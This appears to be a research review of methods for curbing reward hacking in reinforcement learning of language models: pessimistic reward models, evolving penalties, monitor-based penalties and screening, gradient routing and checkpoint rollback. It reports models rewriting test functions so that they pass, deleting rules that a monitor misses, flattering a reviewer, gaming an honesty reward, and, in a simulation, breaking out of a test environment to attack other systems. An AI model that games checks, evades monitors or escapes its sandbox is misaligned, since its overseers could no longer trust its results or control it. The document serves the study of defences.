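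Verma recommends a smooth version of this gate when the reward rises while evaluation scores fall, and mentions a run where the reward climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy declined. The gate has a drawback on hard problems, though. The policy learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong, whereas partial credit would have given it some direction.

Gating a bonus on correctness may not be enough. The brevity bonus in the length experiments by Lee and colleagues was already gated, yet one of the runs without a length penalty still degenerated. The gate also relies on the correctness check, so a policy that rewrites the test gets the bonus along with the rest of the reward.

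### Scoring doubtful responses low

A reward model is least reliable on responses unlike any in the human comparisons it learned from. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrain the reward model to give such responses low scores. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. Sample n responses to a prompt from a base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
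2. Measure how far its score exceeds the score of a response from a reference policy.
3. Update the reward model to shrink that gap, while still predicting the human comparisons well.

The quantity that the reward model minimises is

V_r(best of n) − V_r(reference) + w · L(r)

where V_r is the average score under reward model r, L(r) is its prediction loss on the human comparisons, and w is the weight of that loss.

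The last term discourages lowering scores that the data support. Suppose people preferred response A to response B, and the model scores A two points higher. The loss on that comparison is 0.13, and it would rise to 0.69 if the model lowered A's score to B's. If a response resembles nothing in the comparisons, lowering its score adds little to the loss.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on the TL;DR summaries. Summaries selected from several samples by the ordinary reward model beat the human-written summary 32.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those selected by the pessimistic model. They then trained a policy against the pessimistic model using PPO without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the distribution of the training data, but its summaries were generally as good as or better than those from three established methods, including the chi-squared method of Huang, Zhan and colleagues.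 On a film-review task where the true reward was known, it scored significantly higher than the alternatives.

Of the repairs in this section, PET has the most direct evidence that a better reward can replace the KL penalty. But its theoretical guarantee applies to choosing the best of n samples, and only compares the result with policies that the data cover. Choosing the best of 64 samples moves a policy at most about 3.2 nats from its base, whereas PPO can move it much further and may find exploits that never appeared among the samples. Pessimism also cannot correct a mistake in the comparisons. If labellers prefer copied sentences, as Ziegler and colleagues suspected, the prediction loss helps keep the score for copying high.

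### Adding penalties as exploits appear

PET finishes repairing the reward model before the final policy trains on it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, make repairs during the run. Their method, Dynalize, subtracts half a point from the reward model's score for each penalised habit in a response:

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that apply to y)

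Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses to 16 prompts, along with their scores and the signs of their advantages. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and may add one penalty to a list if a habit appears in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every training response against the current list. A penalty leaves the list after any step in which no response triggers it.

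Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients in counselling and writing short stories. They used separate benchmarks to estimate the true reward.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
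| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize gave better responses and lower reward-model scores on both tasks. Quality still declined after its peak, by about two-fifths as much as with the reward model alone. Some of that decline may be noise, because the peak is the best of many checkpoints and its measured quality is partly due to chance.

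The exploits were mostly habits that would be harmless in a single response. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and eventually almost every story contained the word "galactic". Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty covered it. After training on the reward model alone, the average counselling reply showed more than four of the habits that Dynalize had found. After training with the penalties, it showed fewer than two, although the most common habits never disappeared completely.

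A penalty works best while some responses still avoid the habit it targets. If all 16 responses in a group open with "Okay", a half-point penalty lowers each reward and the group's average by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. All 16 responses almost never share the habit when 60% of responses have it, but they would in 85% of groups when 99% have it.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize discovered, but policies hacked the new version too. Results improved again when they added the evolving penalties to the retrained model. This suggests that repairing a reward model once is not enough, because further training exposes other flaws.

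The experiments do not show whether Dynalize could replace a KL penalty, because the loss already included a penalty of this kind, Moonshot AI's moving-reference penalty. The policies that trained on the reward model alone hacked that model despite this penalty.

### Penalising hacks or discarding them

Developers who already know what a hack looks like can use a monitor to flag it. *Steering RL Training*, a study that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, compares a penalty, which lowers the reward of a flagged response, with screening, which removes the response from the update.

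The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model's code could replace that function with its own. A response counted as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests and failed the real ones. Passing earned 3 points, and using the required code format earned 0.5.

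Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. In every run without an intervention, the model discovered the loophole within about 80–100 steps. After 200 steps, the models hacked about 79% of the time on test problems, even though the researchers had changed the function's name. In another 14% of responses, the code was correct but replaced the test function anyway. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

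The researchers set the penalty to 3 points, which cancelled the reward for passing. They ran each combination of monitor and intervention three times. The probe in the table is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the judge is Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
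| Probe | about 80% | 0% hacking | hacking took over in one of three runs |
| Judge | about 50% | some protection | hacking took over in two of three runs |

They also reduced the perfect monitor's accuracy to 90% and 70% by flipping some of its labels. Penalties again prevented more hacking than screening. But at 90% accuracy, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate across the three was 15%. The probe was less accurate than this monitor but did better, perhaps because it detected behaviour that leads up to hacking. The judge produced many false positives but caught 85–95% of the hacks, which helps explain why its penalties still worked.

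The perfect monitors did not reduce coding skill. Models trained with either intervention solved more problems than models trained without a loophole, and the researchers are not sure why.

### Why screening let hacking grow

Hacking rose slowly under screening, even with a perfect monitor. The policy kept replacing the test function in correct responses, and did so more often over time, even though screening removed every full hack.

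The scoring rules may explain this. Suppose the policy solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the test function, and its own tests always pass.

| Response | Average reward with screening | Average reward with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the test function alone | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replaces the test function | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Screening removes wrong answers that replace the test function but keeps wrong answers that don't. Replacing the function therefore appears always to succeed, and training reinforces it. On problems that the policy cannot solve, the same habit produces a hack. The penalty keeps the wrong answers in the average, so training does not reinforce the habit. This explanation is inferred from the reward rules, but it fits the growth that the researchers saw.

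Screening can also fail suddenly when it removes too much. In one run, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was much less accurate. The judge then flagged nearly every response. Almost all of the few left were hacks, and hacking spread quickly because they made up most of each update.

### How inaccurate penalties cause harm

A penalty can be too small if the monitor misses some hacks. With a monitor that catches 90% of them, a hack earns on average

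0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure earns 0.5 points, so training still favours the hack on problems the policy cannot solve. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points would lower the hack's average to −0.1. The researchers give this calculation to explain the run in which hacking took over with a 90% accurate monitor. It can't be the full explanation, because a hack would average 1.4 points if the 70% monitor missed 30% of hacks, yet none of the penalty runs with that monitor ended with hacking above 20%. Chance probably matters too, since the policy must produce a few hacks that escape the penalty before it can learn from them.

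Larger penalties also do more damage when the monitor wrongly flags a response. A correct solution flagged this way earns 0.5 points, as if it had failed. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so it may lower the probability of sound code along with everything else. Screening only removes a wrongly flagged solution from the batch, so the policy loses a good example but does not learn to avoid it. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening had a solve rate about 2.3 percentage points higher than models trained with penalties.

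The study doesn't report a KL setting, so it doesn't show whether a monitor works without a KL penalty. It also turned off the model's reasoning. Leaving it on might have given the policy more ways to mislead a judge.

### Confining what the policy learns from hacks

A monitor's mistakes are more dangerous when they follow a pattern. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code environment described earlier, after a supervised stage that included some hacks. The policy could hack the reward by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or changing the problem. The monitor caught every hack of the first kind and none of the others.

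With a penalty on flagged responses, the policy stopped replacing the test but learned to delete the rule, which was still rewarded, and did so in about 26% of responses. A developer who trusted the monitor would have seen no hacking. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which doesn't change the reward of flagged responses. It adds two sets of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete, and leaves the original weights frozen. Both sets are active when the policy generates responses to the flawed task. The trainer then treats each response according to the monitor's verdict:

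- An unflagged response updates both sets.
- A flagged response updates only the set that the developer will delete, with double the usual weight.

The trainer also runs the model on other programming problems that have no loophole, with only the first set active, so that the model learns to work without the second set. After training, the developer deletes the second set.

Detected hacks still earn full reward under GRAFT, so the policy gains nothing by switching to a kind the monitor misses. Before the deletion, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of responses. Afterwards, hacking of every kind was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before reinforcement learning. This drop in hacking depended on separating the updates. When the researchers let every response update both sets and then deleted the second, the model solved as many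 problems but still hacked about 22% of the time.

In a toy task, a very small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra points for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed". Penalising flagged responses taught the model to write "indeed" every time, and GRAFT avoided this. However, in the toy tasks the researchers also penalised flagged responses from the version of the model they intended to keep, so those results don't come only from separating the updates.

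Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in their summary of the work, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, that they tested GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors. GRAFT also needs examples that a monitor has flagged. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tests a related method without labelled hacks, but that method suppressed only about 63% of the hacking. Ward and colleagues kept a KL term in their loss, so their results don't show that a developer can safely remove it.

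### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Repairing the reward may not be enough once an exploit has become common. If one response in 1,000 is an honest solution, only 0.8% of groups of eight responses contain one. The repaired scorer gives every response in the other groups zero, so those groups provide no learning signal. Returning to an earlier checkpoint restores the lost variety, including honest solutions for the repaired reward to reinforce.

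Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, the company noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The habit had spread from environments whose prompts did. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers.

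Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from a checkpoint that predated these habits. It also changed the environments to prevent the model from learning them again. A rollback alone would have left the rewards for both habits in place. Anthropic does not report the run's KL setting or measure how much the rollback and the environment changes each contributed.

Further repairs took much longer. The number of training environments was growing faster than the company could check them, so in April it froze changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as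 false alarms.

To see what such flaws can cause, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that were open to hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its task. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to that degree, which is good evidence that flawed rewards can do harm well outside the tasks that contain them.

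Rollback shares a weakness with penalties, since both respond to the hacking that developers can see. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed reward hacking may merely push a model towards forms that are harder to notice. A developer who keeps rolling back until the warning signs stop could end up with a policy whose exploits no longer produce those signs. Checking the resumed run with a test not used in deciding to roll back would reduce this risk.
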